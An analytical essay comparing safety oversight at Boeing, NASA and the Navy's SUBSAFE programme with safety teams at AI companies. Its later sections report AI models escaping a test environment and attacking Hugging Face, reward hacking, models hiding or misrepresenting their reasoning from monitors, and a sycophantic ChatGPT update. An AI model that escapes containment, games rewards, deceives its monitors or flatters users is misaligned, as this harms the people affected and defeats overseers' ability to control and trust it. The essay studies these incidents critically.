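The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, reduces its workload by delegating some tasks to employees of aircraft manufacturers under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization. If Boeing redesigns a cargo door, its design engineers prepare tests and calculations to show that the door meets the safety rules. Another Boeing engineer, from the company's delegated unit, examines this evidence and decides on the FAA's behalf whether the door complies. Other members of the unit inspect parts and finished aircraft. When the FAA allows it, they also issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate.

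Boeing's unit had more than 1,000 members in 2024, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a report by an outside panel. While they do the FAA's work, members are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. Boeing has to give them enough authority and keep other duties from interfering. They have a kind of stop authority that few internal safety teams have, because Boeing needs their signature and the power behind it belongs to the state, but Boeing still pays them.

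In 2016, while Boeing was seeking approval for the 737 MAX, it surveyed its employees who represented the FAA. Of those who responded, 39 per cent had perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to a 2020 report on the aircraft by the House of Representatives' transportation committee. One MAX crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down.

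The FAA ran its own survey in 2021, and 35 per cent of the 32 unit members it asked voiced concerns about pressure or independence. With so small a sample, the share in the whole unit could plausibly have been anywhere from about 20 to 52 per cent, even if the FAA had picked the members at random. The two surveys are better evidence that the problem continued after the crashes than that it grew or shrank.

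Neither survey shows that pressure led anyone to approve something unsafe. The House committee came closer to showing this. It reported that several of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about a 2012 simulator session in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. These employees had the access that supporters of internal teams value, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

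### New reporting lines and old pay decisions

After the crashes, Boeing separated the unit's administration from the design engineers and business units in 2021, and in 2022 it set up an ombudsperson programme to advise unit members with concerns about their work. Congress had also ordered an outside review. The 24 panel members came mostly from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines and other manufacturers. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. In February 2024 they published 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

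The FAA panel concluded that the new structure had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, and that Boeing now made clear to its staff that unit members were independent. But managers could still punish a member through salary or the ranking that decides who is furloughed first. The company supervisor who influenced an engineer's pay and career could also take part in the yearly audit of that engineer's work for the FAA. Some members said that after someone raised a concern about interference, their managers treated them differently or gave them assignments they had not asked for.

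Boeing had not fully carried out the reorganisation. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and kept reporting to the old ones, and the company's written procedures still described the previous structure.

The handling of complaints had a similar weakness, because a manager who decided staff pay and promotion might also have to investigate a safety report from the same reporting line. Boeing had opened a confidential reporting website in 2019, but employees doubted that it would keep them anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not confirm that anyone systematically recorded and resolved these concerns.

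Little of the pay of Boeing's senior executives depended on safety. Product safety accounted for about 4 per cent of their annual bonus for 2022, or roughly $40,000 of a $1 million bonus. Their long-term awards also required them to complete safety training, but completing training doesn't show that products became safer.

The panel relied heavily on interviews, and Boeing's lawyers had briefed some interviewees beforehand, which may have made them cautious. It did not investigate particular accidents or test whether individual approvals were correct. It asked Boeing for figures on whether the changes to the unit had worked, but Boeing supplied none. The panel could therefore describe how managers could still retaliate, but not how often they did.

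In the interviews, FAA staff also described cases in which their own managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both a unit member and the FAA team supervising the unit, without consulting either. A new reporting line inside Boeing cannot stop FAA managers from overruling unit members in this way.

### Who makes the final inspection?

The FAA stopped Boeing's unit from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in November 2019, and for the 787 in February 2022 because of production problems. FAA inspectors took over the work. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, explains why this could help. FAA managers thought that unit members faced the most pressure at the final inspection, because the certificate is the last step before delivery. Boeing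 could present an aircraft to its own unit at any time but had to book a slot with FAA inspectors.

Yet the change did not prevent the next serious failure. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier, when only the FAA could issue certificates for that model. A photograph from the factory showed the panel closed, with bolts missing in three visible places. Inspectors who see only the finished aircraft may miss such a defect whoever pays them, so independent inspection at the last step can't replace checks during assembly.

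By then, FAA managers had already asked to give Boeing its authority back. The official who drafted the request in August 2023 thought quality was steadily improving. But the Inspector General analysed the same inspection data and found that the average number of issues per 737 inspection had risen by 0.091 a month, or by nearly three between December 2020 and July 2023. The FAA had completed only three inspections of the 787. Its managers told the auditors that they had criteria for returning the authority, but could not produce any.

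The managers who made the request also didn't know about the FAA's open investigations into pressure on unit members. Boeing had reported 34 allegations, and the FAA had closed 14 of them, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been under review for more than 454 days on average. Boeing used to take almost six months to notify the FAA of an allegation. After it updated its procedures in June 2023, it did so within seven days, but its notifications still left out details that the FAA needed to judge whether Boeing had investigated properly.

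Penalties have been small. Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020) reported allegations that at least four managers in South Carolina had put undue pressure on unit members or interfered with them. The FAA (2025) later found that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the member had determined that it did not comply with the standards.

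The FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million, the most the law allowed, for that and for hundreds of quality violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Boeing paid in January 2026, according to Reuters' *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). In 2023, Boeing took in that much revenue about every 20 minutes. Senator Richard Blumenthal called the fine inadequate because Boeing could absorb it as a cost of doing business.

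The FAA nevertheless returned the authority in stages. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years. From 29 September 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing certify some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with the two issuing certificates in alternating weeks. The two had comparable results over eight months, so the FAA (2026) allowed Boeing to certify all of these aircraft from 20 July 2026. FAA inspectors now have more time to look for problems earlier in production. Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the FAA had also raised its monthly limit on 737 MAX production from 38 to 47 over the previous year.

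This comparison is better evidence than the FAA had in 2023, but weaker than the surprise re-checks of the same chimneys in Gujarat, because Boeing and the FAA inspected different aircraft. Similar findings could mean that both were thorough or that both missed the same defects. Boeing's inspectors also presumably knew the regulator would compare the results, so they might behave differently now that the alternate weeks have ended. The FAA's announcement gives no figures or threshold, although the agency had accepted the Inspector General's recommendation to set measurable criteria.

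Approving a design, which was the problem in the MAX crashes, is also separate from certifying individual aircraft. When the FAA (2026) approved the smaller MAX-7 in August, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, crew alerts and other safety-critical areas. The regulator thus kept more of the most dangerous design questions for itself while handing back routine certification. In November, the Inspector General opened another audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers (Focal News, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, 2026).

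### Challenger and Columbia

NASA had no shareholders and checked its own spacecraft, but its safety staff had less power than Boeing's. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold.

The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended not launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged them over the telephone. Thiokol's managers then conferred among themselves and withdrew the recommendation. The presidential commission on the accident, led by William Rogers, reported in 1986 that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

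The Rogers Commission called its chapter on NASA's safety programme "The Silent Safety Program". The safety offices at two NASA centres reported to the organisations whose work they were supposed to check. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. NASA had also cut safety staff at the centre in charge of the boosters while it was trying to launch more often.

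A safety officer on the call might not have changed the decision. The people who knew the seals best had already objected and been overruled, and an officer with no analysis of their own would have had little to add.

The Columbia accident supports this doubt. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch and hit its left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. The shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February, again killing seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged in its 2003 report that NASA might have been able to send a second shuttle to rescue the crew if it had understood the damage early enough.

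This time safety staff attended the meetings, but the board found them passive. They depended on the shuttle programme for money and could not do detailed analyses independently, so they had to accept the programme's reasoning or argue against people who knew more. Managers expected the engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger before asking for pictures, but the engineers needed the pictures to prove it. Thiokol's engineers had also had to show that a launch would be unsafe, instead of NASA having to show that it would be safe.

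In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained why experienced people had accepted damaged O-ring seals for years. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the seals under the original design, but it did on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Engineers studied the damage, found reason to think the joint had enough safety margin, and recorded the risk as acceptable. The next flight returned safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, not with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

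The same thing happened with the foam. Under the shuttle's requirements, debris should not hit it, but foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Managers came to see the foam loss as a maintenance problem.

Vaughan argued that NASA's managers mostly followed the agency's rules and believed that the Challenger launch was safe. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who objected to the launch, blamed managers far more directly for overriding the engineers. Both explanations could be partly right, since managers under pressure may find a familiar risk easier to accept. If Vaughan is right, a separate reporting line is not enough, because safety staff who have signed off on the same damage for years will also think it normal.

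The Columbia board therefore recommended a technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every exception to them, so that a programme manager could no longer relax a requirement to keep a launch date. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA set up such an authority in 2005 and the next year gave much of its work to senior engineers at the agency's field centres whose funding came from outside the programmes.

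In an early test, before a July 2006 shuttle launch, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both formally recommended against flying because foam might break off another part of the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Neither official appealed, and the crew returned safely. Unlike in 1986, the person who decided to launch knew who disagreed and why.

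The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without another loss, but this is weak evidence that the reform worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it had about a 68 per cent chance of completing the next 22 safely. It also inspected the shuttle's heat shield in orbit on these flights, which could have reduced the danger even if reporting lines had stayed the same.

### SUBSAFE

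The Columbia board looked to the Navy for a better model. The American submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. Navy investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, the reactor had then shut down, and the crew had been unable to empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface. Within months, the Navy set up a programme called SUBSAFE to keep water out of its submarines and make sure that crews can recover if water gets in.

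In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the engineer Nancy Leveson describes how the programme divides power among three groups. Project managers control money and schedules. A technical authority sets the safety requirements and decides whether to allow exceptions. A third group checks compliance. A project manager who wants a cheaper valve must choose one that the technical authority accepts, then convince the compliance group that the shipyard installed it correctly. None of the three can certify a submarine over the others' objections.

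The compliance group works from what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning measurements, tests or observations that someone else can verify. For a hull weld, this might include the metal's composition, the welder's qualifications and inspection results. An experienced engineer's assurance that the weld looks fine does not count. If the record is missing, the Navy treats the weld as uncertified even if it is perfect. SUBSAFE thus puts the burden on the builder to prove safety, the reverse of NASA, where engineers had to prove danger.

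Auditors examine each submarine before certification and regularly visit the shipyards and other organisations that do the work. Audit teams include people from other shipyards, who know the work but do not answer to the managers they are auditing. Audits also cover the headquarters staff who run the programme. Yearly staff training includes the loss of Thresher, to guard against the gradual acceptance of risk that Vaughan described.

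These checks can still fail if the evidence is false. Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, pleaded guilty in 2021 to fraud after falsifying strength and toughness results for steel castings used in submarine hulls. More than 240 batches of steel passed through the system with false results between 1985 and 2017. A colleague at the foundry noticed the altered records. The Navy found no hull that had failed as a result, but it had to spend time and money assessing the affected submarines. An audit that compares documents with requirements can miss this kind of fraud unless someone also repeats the tests.

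SUBSAFE's record is nevertheless impressive. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. At that rate, it would have lost about 21 more by the end of 2026. It has lost only one since, Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people on board and did not have full SUBSAFE certification. In 2005 the submarine San Francisco ran into an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the hull held and the crew brought the submarine to the surface.

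Comparing against the old loss rate exaggerates SUBSAFE's benefit, because that rate includes primitive submarines from the First World War onwards. Navigation, steel and training all improved after 1963. Better technology alone doesn't guarantee safety, since the Soviet and Russian navies lost several nuclear submarines in the same period. But Britain's Royal Navy, with its own safety arrangements, has not lost a submarine at sea since 1951, so SUBSAFE may not be the only way to get such a record. The cause of Scorpion's loss is also uncertain. If a torpedo or battery exploded, as some investigators have suggested, certification might not have saved it.

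The Navy's submarine safety programme has an easier task than most safety teams. The Navy is the customer, the operator and the author of the rules, and its own sailors die if a hull fails. It does not lose sales to a rival when it delays a submarine, and the few shipyards that can build one can't sell it to a less demanding buyer. But NASA's failures show that being a public body is not enough. NASA had promised Congress frequent flights, and the people responsible for keeping that promise also paid for the safety checks.

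SUBSAFE's narrow goal also helps. Engineers know what seawater does to a pipe and can test a joint against a fixed pressure. The programme doesn't cover every danger on board, such as the fire a shipyard worker set in 2012 that damaged the submarine Miami so badly that the Navy scrapped it. A safety team at an AI company often has no agreed pass mark. It could adopt SUBSAFE's rule that builders must supply evidence, but it would find it harder to be as certain about what evidence is enough.

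### What accident cases can establish

A single case can disprove a general claim. Columbia shows that safety staff can be present and still not speak up, and the Alaska Airlines aircraft shows that a final government inspection can fail to catch what the factory missed. The cases also show in detail how a warning gets lost, which a correlation across 72 banks cannot do. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens or how much a different structure would have helped.

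The main difficulty is that people investigate failures but rarely successes. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 engineering projects, 800 have safety staff who depend on the project for money. One per cent of these end in disaster, as do one per cent of the other 200. Investigators would examine ten disasters and find dependent safety staff in eight. They might well blame the dependence, although it made no difference. To discover this, they would have to look at the 990 projects that did not end in disaster.

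The managers who discussed Challenger's launch made a similar mistake with the O-ring seals. They considered only the flights on which the seals had suffered heat damage, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather, and saw no clear link with temperature. The link became clear when the Rogers Commission added the flights without damage. Damage had occurred on only 3 of the 20 flights with seals at 66 degrees Fahrenheit or warmer, but on all 4 of the flights at 63 degrees or colder. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

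NASA's safety organisation should also be judged by the 111 shuttle flights that returned safely while it was in place, though it changed somewhat after 1986. Its weaknesses may have made each flight more dangerous, but they did not make disaster likely on any particular one. Investigators who know that a crew died can also find warnings that were much harder to pick out at the time, among hundreds of other concerns that came to nothing.

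The evidence on SUBSAFE has the opposite bias, because people study the programme for its success and nobody has collected examples of programmes that separated powers in the same way and achieved little. The comparison with NASA and Boeing is therefore between one famous success and two famous failures. The three also differ in technology, competition, the number of vehicles they operate and how precisely they can define danger, so these cases can't isolate the effect of where safety staff sit in the organisation.

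Separate investigators examining different machines at Boeing and NASA found that the people under review had influence over the reviewers' pay or budgets, and the Gujarat trial suggests that such influence matters. Together, these findings make it more reasonable to believe that the dependence did some harm, although the accidents alone could not prove it.

Better evidence would come from records of every objection, including those that managers accepted. The FAA's list of 34 allegations at Boeing is a start, because it does not work backwards from a crash, but it contains only complaints of pressure. It omits cases in which a unit member refused to sign and managers simply fixed the aircraft.

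## What have safety teams at AI companies been able to change?

AI companies do not publish their safety staff's objections, so outsiders have to piece the record together from company statements, leaks and former employees' accounts. Companies tend to announce the models they held back, while former employees mostly talk about warnings that managers ignored. Outsiders don't hear about a warning that leads an engineer to fix a model before release.

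Closures of safety teams get most of the attention, but they harm the public only if they change what companies build or release. The record on those decisions is more mixed. Since April 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted or delayed powerful models on safety grounds. They usually write that "we" decided, so it is hard to tell whether a safety team was responsible.

### Ethics teams from 2020 to 2023

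Early safety teams at technology companies mostly worked on discrimination and misinformation. Within three years, four large companies closed such teams, shrank them or lost the people who led them.

| Company | What happened | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Timnit Gebru, who co-led the Ethical AI team, left in December 2020. Google fired the other leader, Margaret Mitchell, in February 2021. | Gebru had resigned (she says Google fired her). Mitchell had moved confidential files out of the company. |
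| Twitter | Dismissed nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company | It was losing money and cut about half of all its staff |
| Microsoft | Cut its ethics and society team to about seven people in October 2022 and closed it in March 2023 | It was still investing in responsible AI and kept a central office for it |
| Meta | Broke up its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022 and its Responsible AI team in November 2023 | Most of the staff would do similar work elsewhere in the company |

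The dispute at Google began when managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. Managers said the paper ignored relevant research, while many of Gebru's colleagues saw this as censorship. The dispute was about what staff could publish, and no product decision depended on it.

Twitter's team helped change a product. In 2020 users complained that Twitter's photo-cropping software favoured white faces. The team tested it and found a small bias towards white people and a larger one towards women, and in 2021 Twitter stopped cropping most photos in its phone app. The team could measure the bias better than an outsider could, but Twitter had promised to rely less on the software soon after the complaints, before the team published its results.

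Microsoft's ethics team warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could imitate living artists closely enough to threaten their income. The team suggested blocking artists' names. Employees told the newsletter Platformer in 2023 that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking the names. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch because of concerns in the team's memo. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made smaller changes than the team suggested.

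### OpenAI's changing teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff more often than any other leading developer. In July 2023 it announced the Superalignment team, which was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team. OpenAI promised them 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by that date, for use over the four years.

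This promise was less generous than it sounded. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power, used them in the first year, and then doubled its use every year, it would have used 1,500 units over the four years. A fifth of the original 100 units is 20, or 1.3 per cent of that total, whereas a fifth of the total would be 300.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and never provided the share it had promised. OpenAI said it was integrating the researchers more deeply into its other research. Sam Altman, its chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company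 had much more to do.

In October 2024 OpenAI also broke up AGI Readiness, a team that advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI as capable as people. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left to publish more freely. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

A third team, Mission Alignment, lasted from September 2024 until early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". OpenAI had created the team to promote the company's mission, so its closure is weak evidence that anyone stopped testing models.

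The change in July 2026 affected more important work. Johannes Heidecke, who had overseen tests for dangerous capabilities, was leaving after two years as head of safety systems, and Saachi Jain became interim head. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo in which the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety staff under a research leader.

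Weeks later, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. A spokesperson denied this, telling Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. OpenAI did not dispute the newspaper's report that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the separate risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The disagreement is partly about whether specialists in different groups who report to the same person still count as a team.

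Constantin thought something was lost in the new arrangement because no single team now had a complete overview. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The company had defended disbanding its Superalignment team in almost the same way two years earlier.

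### Models that companies held back

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, after its tests showed that the model was much better at hacking than earlier models. The aim was to let these organisations repair important software before attackers had similar tools. The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence and agreed that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, but was less sure that it was much better at finding them.

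The restriction probably depended on the people who tested the model, because managers would not otherwise have known how dangerous it was. It is less clear whether the testers asked for the restriction or whether managers had ever wanted a wider release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that when Anthropic launched a safer version in June, Dianne Penn, a product executive, called the release "deliberately more conservative". Product managers therefore at least accepted the limits.

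OpenAI has given a fuller account of its own pauses. In July 2026 some of its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shortly afterwards, tests of another model, Astra, suggested it might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. A model reaches that threshold if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

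OpenAI described the response in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). Some of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | The main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on research computers in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Until each type of work had passed a review | The attack on Hugging Face |
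| Work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Until the work met them; much of it was still on hold on 18 August | Tests could not rule out Critical capability |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | To secure research systems and extend monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | To gather more evidence that the model would behave as intended |

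The second pause is among the best public evidence that insiders' tests can stop work at an AI company. OpenAI wrote that it had reached its conclusion the previous night, based on evaluations "over the past few days" and expert assessments. Outsiders would be unlikely to have had the access to reach that conclusion so quickly. OpenAI's published framework also required it to act, because a model at the Critical threshold must have safeguards during development.

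OpenAI did not name the team that ran the tests or the person who ordered the pause. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group would recommend safeguards and the company's leadership would decide. The attack on Hugging Face also makes it harder to credit a safety team, because almost any management would tighten security after its models attacked another company. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic also paused some evaluations that summer after a similar escape.

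The pauses were expensive, and OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. The company also gave staff something close to the authority to stop work in progress. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. As in the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to continue. The rule applies to training and testing but does not let those teams block a release.

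On 1 September, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that a broad release of Astra was coming soon, but that only a limited group of testers would be able to use the model's full power. OpenAI then formally classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that, in expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them. OpenAI still released the model, but the finding changed when and how it did so.

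One of the safeguards may also have become weaker. In August OpenAI was using monitors that read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. InfoQ noted that OpenAI's report on the finished model described a substantial decline in how well people could monitor that reasoning. OpenAI also inspects its models' actions and internal activity, so it had other ways to catch an attack, but it was releasing a more dangerous model whose reasoning was harder to check.

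Anthropic announced a training delay in November 2026. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted it. He wrote that the company wanted better protection for its model weights, the numbers needed to copy the model, and better evidence of alignment. Anthropic was also free to continue, because in February it had withdrawn its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Axios quoted Anthropic's argument that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if careless rivals carried on.

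In August, Anthropic said its most capable models required no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A month later, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Anthropic's head of alignment publicly quoted his warning that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. The company's safety researchers may have persuaded Amodei, its chief executive, or he may have reached this view himself. Either way, the delay depended on his agreement because no rule required it. Outsiders will be able to judge whether the delay made the next model safer only if Anthropic publishes what it improved in that time.

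### Warnings that did not stop a release

Google's safety standards helped keep a chatbot from the public for years. Before ChatGPT existed, two engineers pressed the company to release the chatbot later known as LaMDA. Executives refused, at least once because it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023. The engineers left in 2021 to start their own company. Google released Bard, which used the same technology, about four months after ChatGPT appeared.

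According to Bloomberg, members of Google's AI governance team submitted a risk evaluation saying that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm, and the team's head, Jen Gennai, overruled them. Gennai said that she added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards. Even on her account, the reviewers' conclusion did not prevent the release. The team had its own leader and a formal process, but its standards were easier to maintain before a competitor had millions of users. Bouvard and Lee's model of competing financial firms predicts that competition will make such standards harder to maintain.

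Some expert testers at OpenAI had a vaguer concern in April 2025. They felt that the behaviour of an updated version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released the update and soon found that the model flattered users excessively, encouraged their anger and approved of impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

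OpenAI admitted in a review the following month that this had been the wrong call. It had no test for flattery, so the testers had only their impression to set against favourable figures from users. NASA engineers had a similar problem when they couldn't prove they needed pictures of Columbia's wing without having the pictures. The testers' warning came too late to change that update, but it led OpenAI to promise that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the measurements looked good. OpenAI's account doesn't establish that these testers belonged to a safety team.

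Managers can also bypass a review. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of their most powerful models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its search engine in India without seeking the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this and later confirmed it.

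Meta's internal reviewers failed to stop rules that allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Reuters published parts of the internal rulebook in August 2025 and reported that legal, policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had the company's chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said those passages were wrong, and questions from Reuters prompted it to remove them. The reviewers' failure is consistent with capture, but carelessness or overwork could also explain it, and Reuters did not show that management had pressured them.

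### Decisions that outsiders cannot explain

When a company doesn't release a model, that doesn't necessarily mean its safety team influenced the decision. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed Model 2, a system that its staff used heavily for programming and generating data but that it had no plans to release. The company told Axios that it routinely trains experimental models that it never intends to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Axios, 2026).

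Less is known about decisions at Google DeepMind. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before it published a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limitations. It called the release experimental. Google's safety staff may have finished their tests before the release, but users could not check this at the time.

Google DeepMind nevertheless ranked in the top three of one outside safety index, with Anthropic and OpenAI and far ahead of Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to Axios, the index found that Meta and xAI had risk-management frameworks but no commitments to safety monitoring, and had not shown that they invested more than minimally in safety research. The ranking may partly reflect openness, since companies that publish more will tend to score higher, but a company with good safety research would have reason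 to publish some of it.

Few, if any, xAI releases are known to have been delayed by a safety team. When the company's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts in July 2025, xAI blamed a faulty update but did not say whether safety staff had reviewed it. In February 2026 *The Verge* quoted a former employee who called safety "a dead org" at xAI. That is one person's opinion, but it is consistent with the lack of published evidence that a safety team has delayed a release.

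Departures are even harder to interpret. Axios (2026) described a wave of them at xAI that month, along with warnings from experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, some of whom had quit in protest. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported the argument that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

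People who resign in protest give up pay and influence, which is a reason to take them seriously. But satisfied employees rarely announce that they are staying, and people outside safety teams leave too. CTech noted that OpenAI's former chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, and several other executives left in 2026. A resignation can show that someone lost confidence in the company, but it usually doesn't show which finding managers ignored.

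Departures sometimes force a change. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause, and OpenAI freed former employees from it. This let them speak more openly but gave current employees no more power over releases.

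OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, around the start of October 2026. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The researchers published a letter they had sent to the company's leaders and argued that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. Both could be right, since enforcing a genuine rule can still frighten people. It would help to know whether OpenAI has dismissed staff in other departments for similar violations.

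### Employees who doubt that their models are safe to release

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. In internal tests, both companies had found it difficult or impossible to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones.

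According to the sources, a model that learns from rewards can discover that cheating earns a higher score, and more capable models are better at cheating. The sources also reported that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or wrote a misleading version of it. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would be able to deceive their developers, and that many existing safeguards would then stop working.

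Some of the employees thought the problems were fixable, some wanted their companies to stop training new models, and others wanted to keep the strongest models for internal use. Several said that executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profits first.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility began in training. It also said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Its point about internal use is a good one, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were not public, and employees may give an internal model access to code and data that no customer would have.

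Two dozen sources are enough to show that the concern extends beyond one or two unhappy people. They are still a small part of the staff at two large companies, and the most worried employees had the most reason to talk to a journalist. Axios did not identify them, so readers can't tell how many worked on safety or had seen the test results themselves. The Axios report suggests that safety staff and their colleagues had detected the danger and got management's attention. It does not show that managers overruled anyone, because the companies had not yet released the models in question. A better test of safety staff's influence will be whether the companies release those models before solving the problems the employees described.

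### Separate teams or safety staff in every team?

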